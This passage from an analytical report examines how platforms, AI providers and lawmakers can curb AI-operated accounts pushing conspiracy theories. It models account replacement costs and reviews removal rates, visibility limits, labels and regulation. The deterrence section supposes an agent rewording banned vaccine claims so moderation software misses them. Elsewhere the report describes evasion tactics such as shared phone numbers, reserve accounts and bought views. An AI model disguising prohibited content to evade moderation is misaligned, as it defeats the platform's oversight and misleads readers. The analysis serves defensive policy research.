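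Platforms therefore have to rely less on banning hubs when dealing with AI-operated accounts, and more on using one account to find others. This approach would fail if catching one account in an AI network rarely led investigators to the rest, which platforms' records could show.

### A model of replacement

The earlier formula for followers showed that a principal who replaces every lost account can still lose most of the audience. A fuller model, again with invented numbers, adds the reach an account has from its start and the price of replacing it. An account reaches b people a day from its start and g more for each day it survives. Every day the platform removes a proportion h of the accounts, and the principal replaces them at once. The average age of the accounts is then about 1/h days, so their mean daily reach is

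b + g/h

In the earlier formula, every account lasted equally long, so the average age was half an account's lifetime. Here removal is random, and a few long-lived accounts raise the average.

Let b be 50 and g be 10. If the platform removes 1% of accounts a day, the average account is 100 days old and reaches 1,050 people. If it removes 10% a day, the average account is 10 days old and reaches 150. For 1,000 accounts, total reach falls from 1,050,000 to 150,000.

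Replacements also cost money. Suppose each one costs c and the principal can spend B a day. Replacing the losses among n accounts costs n × h × c a day, so the principal can maintain

n = B/(hc)

With a budget of $10 a day and a price of $1 per account, the principal can maintain 1,000 accounts at the lower removal rate but only 100 at the higher one, and total reach falls from 1,050,000 to 15,000. If the price drops to $0.10, the principal can again afford 1,000 accounts, but total reach recovers only to 150,000, a seventh of the original figure.

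The last column of the table shows a different kind of account, which reaches 1,050 people a day from its start and never grows.

| Removed per day | Price of a replacement | Accounts | Total reach if audiences grow slowly | Total reach if audiences are immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | 1,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 10% | $1.00 | 100 | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| 10% | $0.10 | 1,000 | 150,000 | 1,050,000 |

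Cheap accounts therefore don't guarantee that the principal can rebuild an audience cheaply. If audiences grow slowly, faster removal reduces reach in two ways, because the principal has fewer accounts and the remaining ones are younger, with less time to gain followers. Cheaper replacements restore the number of accounts but not their age. If new accounts get their full audience immediately, age doesn't matter, and the principal can recover all the lost reach if replacements are cheap enough.

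Under the model's assumptions, audiences grow steadily and every account runs the same risk of removal. If growth stops after a month, accounts that survive for 100 days have less of an advantage, and faster removal has less effect. If the platform catches popular accounts sooner because more people report them, removal has more effect.

### How fast platforms remove fake accounts

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, give rough real-world values for h. In late 2025, working for a NATO-accredited research centre, they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for their own posts. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this engagement and checked five weeks later how many were gone.

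If the same proportion of the surviving accounts disappears each day, h is −ln(1 − share removed)/35. The last two columns of the table use this value, with the same b and g as in the illustration.

| Platform | Removed after five weeks | Implied removal per day | Implied average age | Mean daily reach in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 4.9% | 20 days | 250 |
| YouTube | 55% | 2.3% | 44 days | 490 |
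| Facebook | 39% | 1.4% | 71 days | 760 |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.7% | 141 days | 1,460 |
| TikTok | 4% | 0.1% | 857 days | 8,600 |

The same account would reach over 30 times as many people on TikTok as on X only because it would survive longer. These are projections, and a network of new accounts would need years to reach an average age of 857 days. The accounts in the study also belonged to businesses that sell engagement, and an AI persona that behaves more carefully might last longer on any of these platforms.

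In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) traced about 2,500 posts by the Russian operation Secondary Infektion on more than 300 sites over six years. Its staff typically opened an account, posted once and abandoned it within an hour. Each time, the researchers write, the staff "effectively reset their following to zero." Almost none of the posts attracted measurable likes or shares.

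That fits the model, in which an account that doesn't survive never reaches more than b people. But many of the operation's stories relied on crude forgeries, and forum users mocked them, so high turnover is not the only explanation. Its one clear success was a leak of apparently genuine trade documents just before Britain's 2019 election. People will spread material that valuable even if the account that posted it has no followers.

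### New accounts with an immediate audience

The second premise is weakest on TikTok, which often recommends videos from accounts users don't follow. The 354 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues monitored had received 4.5 billion views on about 43,800 posts, or roughly 103,000 per post. About 65% of the accounts were created in 2025, so many of them had reached a large audience within months.

Removal can also come too late. One account that posted invented news had more than 85 million views by mid-September 2025 and disappeared in October, probably because TikTok deleted it. Its owner had two other accounts.

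But the researchers found these accounts by scrolling through TikTok's recommendations, so the sample favours accounts that TikTok was already promoting, and a new AI account that nobody saw had little chance of entering it. The total also can't show whether the accounts had a large audience from the start or built one because TikTok let them survive. Only 9% were deleted or renamed during the month of monitoring.

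EDMO's *Analysis of coordinated inauthentic behavior in Moldova 23 days before the elections* offers more direct evidence of immediate reach. It describes TikTok accounts with a few hundred followers and only one or two videos, some of which had 30,000 or 100,000 views. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, could not explain the view counts. The videos had far too few other interactions for that many views, so someone may have bought the views. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that €10 buys 156,000 fake views on X.

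A principal can also buy real distribution. The same researchers placed advertisements through bought accounts on five platforms and got 206,234 views for €130, or about €0.63 per 1,000. An account with an advertising budget can therefore reach people without first building a following. However, the campaign brought much more reach than endorsement, as the advertisements received only 200 likes, or about one for every 1,000 views.

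Operators can also avoid starting from nothing by preparing replacement accounts in advance. Security Affairs' *Symantec spotted a wide spam operation on Twitter* describes a network in which some accounts posted spam while others waited in reserve, with fake followers to make them look popular. When Twitter suspended an account, the spammers promoted a reserve account to take its place. But a platform that identifies the network through traces the accounts share can remove the active and reserve accounts together.

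Age alone doesn't seem to protect an account. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that accounts for sale in the Twitter study averaged about 30 days old, and some were more than a year old. The researchers found little correlation between an account's age and how long it survived after the sale.

The second premise is therefore plausible where accounts depend mainly on followers and doubtful where platforms recommend strangers' posts. Stanusch and colleagues could test it with their existing data, because some of the accounts they studied had opened within hours of when monitoring began. They would need to include accounts that TikTok rarely recommended. If typical new accounts reached nearly as many people in their first week as in their third month, removing them faster would do little to reduce reach unless it also made replacements unaffordable.

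### What a replacement costs

Replacing an account already costs about as little as in the last row of the illustration. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of verifying a new account by text message as $0.10 on X and Instagram and $0.11 on TikTok. These prices exclude the cost of running an AI model and disguising the account's location. Some verifications also fail. Only 21% of attempts to verify American Facebook accounts worked with one large supplier, compared with over 90% with another.

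Prices depend heavily on the country, averaging $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, but $0.26 in the United States. The same budget would therefore buy about one-nineteenth as many accounts in Japan as in the United States. But a principal can register Facebook accounts in a cheap country and use them to post about Japan. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users can see the country code of an account's phone number.

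Platforms can also raise the cost of a working account without changing the seller's price. In the seller study, Thomas and colleagues bought another 14,067 accounts right after Twitter's removals, and Twitter had suspended 90% of them before they arrived. A buyer without a refund would have paid ten times the listed price for each working account. Two weeks later, sellers had started to recover. Only 54% of new purchases arrived suspended, so the cost had fallen to about twice the listed price.

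Principals can reduce the cost of phone verification by using one number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculate that estimates which assume a separate number for each account overstate this cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They cite earlier research on Google in which 58% of abusive phone-verified accounts were registered with numbers that had at least five accounts.

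Sharing a number also creates a trace. Suppose a number costs $0.50, and each account costs another $0.05 to set up. An account with its own number costs $0.55, but an account that shares a number with four others costs $0.15. Using the earlier budget and audiences, and a 1% daily chance that the platform detects each account, the results are:

| Arrangement | Cost per account | Removed per day | Accounts | Total reach |
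|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | $0.55 | 1% | 1,818 | 1.9 million |
| Shared numbers, platform removes only the detected account | $0.15 | 1% | 6,667 | 7 million |
| Shared numbers, platform removes all five | $0.15 | About 5% | 1,333 | 0.3 million |

Whether sharing a number helps the principal therefore depends on what the platform does after it catches one account. The second row uses an assumption that benefits the principal, that a replacement can reuse a place on the old number. Maleki and colleagues favour limiting how many accounts can share a number, which raises the cost of a network but not the cost for someone with only one account.

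The low price of accounts is a serious objection to the precedent, but the cost per person reached is a better measure. Schroeder and colleagues likewise argue that defences should aim to make attacks more expensive and discovery more likely, since they can't prevent every attack. The objection would be right if a principal's cost per 1,000 views stayed the same after a platform greatly increased its removal rate.

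### Following an invented person

Like scripted bots, AI-operated accounts that pose as ordinary citizens should regain almost none of their reach by moving to another platform, because readers have no public figure to follow there.

Some AI accounts do have fans. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the New York Times found at least 304 such accounts on TikTok in 2026. Some had more than 35,000 followers, and individual posts had over half a million views. Donald Trump shared a video of one of these influencers.

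A principal can reuse an invented influencer's face and voice on a new account as easily as a real person can reuse their own, and followers would recognise them. The platform could recognise them too, so a principal who returns to the same site has to choose between keeping the old audience and avoiding detection. On another site, the principal could keep both the face and the name.

For AI accounts, replacement on the same platform may be a greater risk than migration to another. Stanusch and colleagues expect that when TikTok deletes an AI account that serves a popular niche, other AI accounts will take its place. They did not measure this, but it is plausible if viewers care more about the type of video than about who posted it.

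The third premise is therefore probably true of anonymous AI-operated accounts, but it is untested for AI influencers. Researchers could test it by studying the followers of AI influencers whose accounts have disappeared. Monti and colleagues estimated that a fifth or more of QAnon followers on Reddit moved to Voat. If a similar share of an AI influencer's audience followed it to another site, that audience would be about as loyal as a human community.

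### Who can be deterred

Deterrence theory, which Karami and colleagues apply to moderation, holds that punishment deters people when it is severe, certain and swift. It may deter the person punished or others who hear about it. For a human influencer, losing an account can mean losing an income and a public role. For an AI-operated account, the model and its principal have to be considered separately.

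The threat of a ban won't necessarily deter a model. It can affect the model's behavior only if information about bans reaches the model, for example through its instructions, its memory of earlier posts or later training. If an agent instructed to get as many views as possible detects that the platform removes accounts that call vaccines poison, it might drop the claim or reword it so that the platform's software misses it. The platform would record fewer violations in both cases.

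Researchers could distinguish the two responses by giving identical agents the same goal on a simulated platform, warning only some of them about bans, and having people check all the posts for prohibited claims, including disguised ones. If the warned agents made fewer of these claims, the threat of a ban would be a useful influence on models, though this would not show that they feared a ban.

Principals have more to lose from account removals than the AI that runs their accounts. In the replacement model, $10 initially buys 1,050,000 views, at about $0.01 per 1,000. The cost per 1,000 rises to $0.67 if the platform removes accounts ten times faster, then falls to $0.07 if replacements also become ten times cheaper. A spammer who earns $0.20 per 1,000 views would give up at $0.67 but continue at $0.07. Older accounts can also be worth more to a principal because TikTok's payment programme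 requires a minimum number of followers. Of the accounts that Stanusch and colleagues monitored, 129 met that requirement, although only 13% of their posts qualified for payment.

Political principals may care less about cost. After Facebook exposed part of Secondary Infektion in May 2019, the operation posted much less but did not stop. Nimmo and colleagues think exposure may have caused the drop. They also suggest the staff may have had to meet production quotas, in which case poor engagement would not have discouraged them. Recorded Future (2021) found the operation still active and largely ineffective, partly because platforms kept suspending its accounts. Bans can therefore limit a principal's reach without persuading them to stop.

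Exposure may even benefit some of those behind AI-operated accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people who learn of a hidden AI campaign may start to distrust genuine users, which could be the campaign's aim.

Deterrence is most plausible when a known person or company answers for the account, and least plausible when whoever is behind it is anonymous or inattentive. If campaigns continue to combine people and AI, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, the people involved can still lose money or their reputations. But a platform has to identify them before it can threaten them with more than the loss of a cheap account.

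Researchers could use account sellers' sales records to check whether losing accounts deters the people behind them. If customers who had just lost accounts bought at least as many as before, the fall in bots that Karami and colleagues observed would be weak evidence about AI-operated accounts, because it would at most reflect faster deletion.

### The people who remain

Removing every AI-operated account from a community would leave its human members. Suppose the human members' posts get 80,000 views a day and the AI-operated accounts' posts get 20,000. Even if no AI-operated account returns, total views fall by only 20% unless the removal also changes how many views the human members' posts get.

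Removing AI-operated accounts could lower that number. They may have helped more users see people's posts by liking and sharing them. Members might also post less once these accounts stop replying. After the suspensions in Arizona and the January 2021 sweep, many users who had kept their accounts became less active. But those removals included leaders and prominent sharers. Losing hundreds of minor accounts may have little effect on a community.

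People can also continue a campaign that AI accounts started. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes fake accounts whose videos drew anywhere from very few views to hundreds of thousands. The campaign also seemed to involve well-known local influencers who had already expressed pro-Russian views, and some of the first posts named several of them. Removing the fake accounts would leave these influencers and their followers in place. Karami and colleagues' evidence that bots declined more than humans is consistent with this.

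Deleting an account doesn't always remove its engagement with other people's posts. In the experiment with bought engagement, Bluesky removed 55% of the fake accounts, but all of the fake engagement remained four weeks after the purchase. X removed 82% of the accounts, and 43% of the engagement remained. If likes from AI-operated accounts have made a conspiracy theory look popular, human members may keep seeing those likes after the accounts are gone.

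Removing AI-operated accounts would most likely reduce the reach they supplied and have a smaller effect on the human community. That judgement would be wrong if views of human members' posts fell sharply in communities that lost AI-operated accounts but not in similar communities that had none. It would also be wrong if human members gained enough views to replace those the AI-operated accounts had lost, because total reach would then not fall.

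## Restrictions other than removing the account

A platform that suspects an AI model is running an account can show the account's posts to fewer people, label the account, limit how much it posts, or make new accounts harder to open. The company that supplies the model can cut off the operator's access to it, and governments can place duties on the person or organization the model acts for.

### Reducing visibility

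Removing an account alerts its operator to replace it, but if the platform reduces the account's reach instead, the operator may not notice and so may not create a replacement. This advantage will shrink if operators closely track how many views their posts get, as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do.

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit's quarantines. Reddit removes a quarantined forum from search results and recommendations and makes visitors click through a warning, but members can still read and post. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020), Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019. They fitted an interrupted time series to the six months on either side of each quarantine, and did the same for 100 comparison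 forums per case.

| Change after the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| Posting | −52.4% | +3.7% |
| Use of misogynistic or racist words | No significant change | No significant change |

The quarantines kept new people out but didn't change how existing members wrote. The small rise in r/The_Donald's posting was not unusual next to the comparison forums.

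The figures for newcomers probably overstate the effect, because the number of newcomers also fell by an average of 41% in one set of comparison forums and 32% in the other. If both quarantined forums would have had a 41% decline anyway, the quarantines reduced the remaining number by about 65% in r/TheRedPill and 29% in r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest instead that the quarantines depressed activity in the comparison forums, which many of the same people used. Either way, there is little sign of displacement, since only two of the 200 comparison forums gained significantly more newcomers.

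In *Make Reddit Great Again*, Trujillo and Cresci (2022) report less positive results for r/The_Donald. Toxicity there fell sharply just after the quarantine but rose strongly in the longer term, and the news that members shared became less factual. These results are compatible with the unchanged word counts, which covered only racist vocabulary and only the immediate change. But the impeachment inquiry against Trump began three months after the quarantine, so the quarantine may not have caused all of the later rise in toxicity.

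In February 2020 Reddit went further and let only approved users start discussions in r/The_Donald. Activity stopped within weeks, so the limit was effectively a ban. The forum's core members became more toxic elsewhere on Reddit after each measure, and more so after the second.

A community loses more when a platform hides it if casual visitors would otherwise have stayed. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse of a quarantine, when r/conspiracy reached Reddit's homepage after the financier Jeffrey Epstein died on 10 August 2019. Millions of people who didn't subscribe to r/conspiracy could see its posts there. The researchers compared people who first posted in r/conspiracy in the following month with those who first posted in the five weeks between Epstein's arrest and his death.

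Users who joined after Epstein's death left sooner than those who joined before it, whether or not their first post was about him. The results on language are less clear. Among the earlier newcomers, those who first posted about Epstein wrote most like established members, but the larger group who first posted about other subjects wrote least like them on the study's main measure. If the homepage mostly attracts people who soon leave, a conspiracy forum hidden from it will lose many views but few committed members.

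The comparison has some problems. Attanasio and colleagues inferred from dates which users had come through the homepage. They also counted anyone who had not posted earlier in 2019 as a newcomer, so a long-standing member returning after a six-month break would count as new. Such members would most likely fall in the earlier group and make it look more loyal. The paper also reports more newcomers before the death (about 136,000) than after it (97,000), which is odd if the homepage caused a large influx.

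The study also found that established members became less toxic on the day of Epstein's death and stayed that way. This and the later rise in toxicity in r/The_Donald hint that an audience of outsiders restrains a community and that hiding the community removes the restraint, but two forums are too few to establish this.

An AI-operated account can avoid a quarantine by posting in another forum, so a platform would need to reduce the visibility of the account itself. In Karami and colleagues' study, the number of cancer bots fell about as much after Twitter reduced visibility as after it began removals, although the same doubts apply to both estimates.

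### Showing where an account is based

On 22 November 2025, X began to show the country or region it believes each account operates from. Chuai and colleagues used the change to test whether exposing a false claim about location affects the account that made it. From lists compiled before the change, they took 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere. They used difference-in-differences to compare these with 4,100 similar accounts that X placed in the United States, from seven weeks before the change to fourteen weeks after. The data cover 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies.

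The two groups had followed parallel trends before the change. Afterwards, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than expected, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.2% to 15.0%. The gap widened for about four weeks and then held steady.

A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, because people move abroad and forget to update their profiles. Posting fell by 29.2% among accounts in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia, but the 1.0% fall among those in Europe was not significant. The researchers think accounts in Europe are more likely to belong to people who really moved from the United States, so they take the pattern as a sign that accounts with false claims cut back most.

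Reposts and replies per post hardly changed (−1.2%, with an interval from −6.7% to +4.6%). Total engagement per account fell by 14.2%, mostly because there were fewer posts. X puts the location on the profile page, which people don't need to open before reposting.

Chuai and colleagues think lost income explains more of the decline than embarrassment does. Accounts that had posted more about cryptocurrency cut back by 25.7%, and the rest by 13.0%. But accounts that had posted more misleading material did not cut back significantly more than others. The measure therefore seems to work better against fraud than against conspiracy theories.

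Suspensions may account for some of the fall. X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the others by the time the researchers checked, but the suspension dates are unknown. Even if all 125 had posted at the average rate and stopped at once, their suspensions would explain only about 3 of the 13 percentage points.

The study did not measure whether the activity moved elsewhere. Its list of accounts was fixed before the change, so if someone abandoned a supposedly Texan account and opened another with no stated location, the data would show only that the first account went quiet. It didn't track activity on other platforms either. The result is good evidence that exposure makes existing accounts less active, but deceptive posting on X as a whole may have fallen much less.

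### Labels for automated accounts

Labeling accounts as automated would let readers know that a hundred agreeing replies may not come from a hundred people. The location study suggests that a label would have little effect on audiences if it appeared only on the profile. A label on every post would be harder to miss, but its effect on the reach of AI-operated accounts is untested.

Whether a principal will label an account as AI-operated probably depends on whether the account's value lies in seeming human. A weather service loses nothing by admitting that software writes its posts, but a principal running 500 accounts posing as parents won't volunteer the label, because it would defeat the purpose of the campaign. If only honest principals use labels, readers may start to trust unlabelled accounts more.

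Labeling rules could still help enforcement. If AI-operated accounts must identify themselves, a platform can act against one that doesn't without deciding whether its claims about vaccines are false, although it still has to show that a model runs the account.

### Limits, charges and identity checks

Under a posting limit, an operator needs more accounts to produce the same output. Suppose 1,000 accounts each post 100 replies a day, and the platform introduces a limit of 20. The operator would then need 5,000 accounts. At the replacement model's 10% daily removal rate and a price of $0.10 per account, the cost of replacements rises from $10 a day to $50.

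Charging a fee to open an account makes replacing one more expensive. If the fee is $1, a replacement costs $1.10 instead of $0.10, and a budget of $10 a day maintains about 91 accounts instead of 1,000. An ordinary user pays the fee once, while the operator pays it again every time the platform catches an account. The main drawbacks are that a dollar is harder to afford in some countries than in others, and that a payment usually reveals who made it.

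The location study offers a little evidence on paid accounts. The mismatched accounts were about 10 percentage points less likely to have X's paid verification, which fits the idea that a charge deters some deceptive operators. But the mismatched accounts that paid cut their posting by only 4% after the change, compared with 21.4% for those that didn't. The paying group may have included more genuine emigrants, or more operators who had invested too much to stop.

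X's liveness check, which can involve a selfie video, would make a network of thousands of accounts expensive if each account needed a different face. But operators could pay people to complete the check, much as they now pay for phone verification.

Identity checks are also the greatest threat to anonymity. A dissident, or an employee reporting misconduct, may not trust a platform with a video of their face. In principle, an outside body could check each person once and issue a credential that shows only that the holder is a person with no other account on the site. The platform would not learn the person's name, but the outside body might. People could also rent out their credentials.

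### Bans by model providers

An AI company can act where a platform can't, because it can see the requests that produced the posts. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns it described in October 2026. Such a ban can interrupt every social media account that depends on the service, on all platforms at once.

A provider ban fails if the operator can switch to another model. Another company may accept the same customer, or the operator can use their own computers to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can then withdraw. Switching takes some time and may reduce quality, but quality matters little for short political posts, which small models already write cheaply. It would matter more for an adaptive swarm, whose agents have to plan and divide up work, so provider bans may be most effective against the most ambitious campaigns.

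The information an AI provider has about a user may be more useful than a ban. OpenAI discovered a Chinese operation with thousands of fake accounts through a single ChatGPT user. A provider that tells platforms what it knows before banning the user gives them a chance to remove the network together. But this requires the provider to read customers' conversations and share what it finds, including conversations by people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

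Nobody has published data on how long campaigns stay quiet after a provider ban. If most resumed at full volume within days, provider bans would be useful mainly as a source of information.

### Legal duties on providers and principals

The European Union has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The article distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and supply it or put it into use under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority.

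The EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. An agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts, so an agent like MJ Rathbun would have to tell someone like Scott Shambaugh whom it was working for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

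Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, including text. Providers of systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as health or politics. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says a spelling check is not enough. An AI-operated account by definition posts without this review, so its posts about vaccines would need a label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

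The deployer's duty to label AI content has gaps that matter for conspiracy communities. It doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so a believer who runs an agent as a hobby can leave its posts unlabelled, but someone who regularly earns money from the account can't. Platforms that only host the content are not deployers, and the guidelines encourage but don't require them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content.

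The remaining gap concerns open-weight models. The Act covers complete open-source AI systems, but the guidelines exempt a freely released model that is only a component. An organisation that downloads such a model and builds its own posting agent can become the provider of the new system. That organisation then has the duty to disclose, even though it has the most reason to hide and may be in a country where European authorities can't collect a fine.

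American rules are narrower. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of its messages in order to sell something or influence a vote. Running an undisclosed account that claims vaccines cause infertility breaks this law if the aim is to deceive people into buying a supplement, but probably not if the aim is only to make them believe the claim. Disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defence. The law has been in force since July 2019 and exempts companies that provide services to online platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

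A California bill, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have tightened the disclosure rules, but a committee has held it since August 2025. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would have covered accounts that mainly use generative AI and that a reasonable person might take for human, and required them to answer truthfully when asked what they are.

California's separate AI Transparency Act, which requires notices about AI-generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that the act will soon extend to content on social media. According to Ungovr, which tracks AI laws, the new duties for hosting platforms start on 1 January 2027.

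Other states mostly regulate commerce. Maine requires disclosure when a business's chatbot could mislead a consumer into thinking it is human, and New Jersey's law covers the sale or advertising of goods and property. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that nearly all of these laws appear to apply only to one-to-one exchanges with consumers. They would usually not cover a conspiracy account's public posts. Some of these laws also may not last. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, a December 2025 executive order directs the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

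### People restricted by mistake

Every measure that depends on detecting AI-operated accounts will also affect some accounts run by people. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are AI-operated, and its software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 AI-operated accounts and 9,900 accounts run by people. People would own more than half of the flagged accounts, even though the software correctly clears 99% of the accounts people run.

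After a platform flags a person's account, the harm depends on what it does next. Passing a quick check takes a minute, but someone whose account the platform deletes may lose a business. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She made no progress with Meta until the New York Times intervened.

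Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. In March, Meta said it would give AI more power over bans and appeals. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. It also says its older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Neither figure shows how many people Meta bans wrongly. The cases are strong evidence that an appeal can fail even when the mistake is obvious, but not that the newer AI makes more mistakes.

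Milder measures can also do harm. Quietly hiding posts is useful against operators because they don't know it is happening, but it is unfair to people, who can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. Publishing an account's location can expose an emigrant to abuse, and Chuai and colleagues warn about privacy and regional stigma. They recommend treating a location mismatch as a reason to look more closely at an account, not as grounds for punishing it.

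### Whether AI-operated accounts should have different rules

The argument for stricter rules starts with the fact that a principal who loses an AI-operated account can usually still post under their own name, whereas a person banned from X can no longer post there. One principal can also run enough accounts to drown out everyone else in a conversation, so limiting them protects other people's speech. And the threat of a ban may not deter an anonymous principal, so it makes less sense to wait for several violations before acting than it does with a person.

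However, a real person may be speaking through the account. Someone who writes poorly in English, or whose disability makes typing slow, might let a model answer for them and check only some of the replies. What they publish is lawful, and readers may want to see it. A platform can't tell from the posts whether the person approved each one, so a strict rule would also threaten people who use AI only for drafting. A false claim about vaccines also does no less harm when a person writes it, and a platform that concentrated on AI-operated accounts might neglect the human-run accounts that have most of the audience.

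The objections have merit, but mainly against deleting accounts on suspicion. They are much weaker against a visible label or a generous posting limit, which let the person keep speaking and are easy to reverse after a mistake. The worst deception is one person or organization posing as hundreds of independent people, and it is equally deceptive when paid staff write the posts. A rule against hidden networks would cover both AI-run and staff-run accounts without requiring proof that a model wrote anything.

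Labelling rules and posting limits would not stop an AI-operated account that follows them from promoting a conspiracy theory. The platform would have to judge the account's posts by the same standards as a person's.
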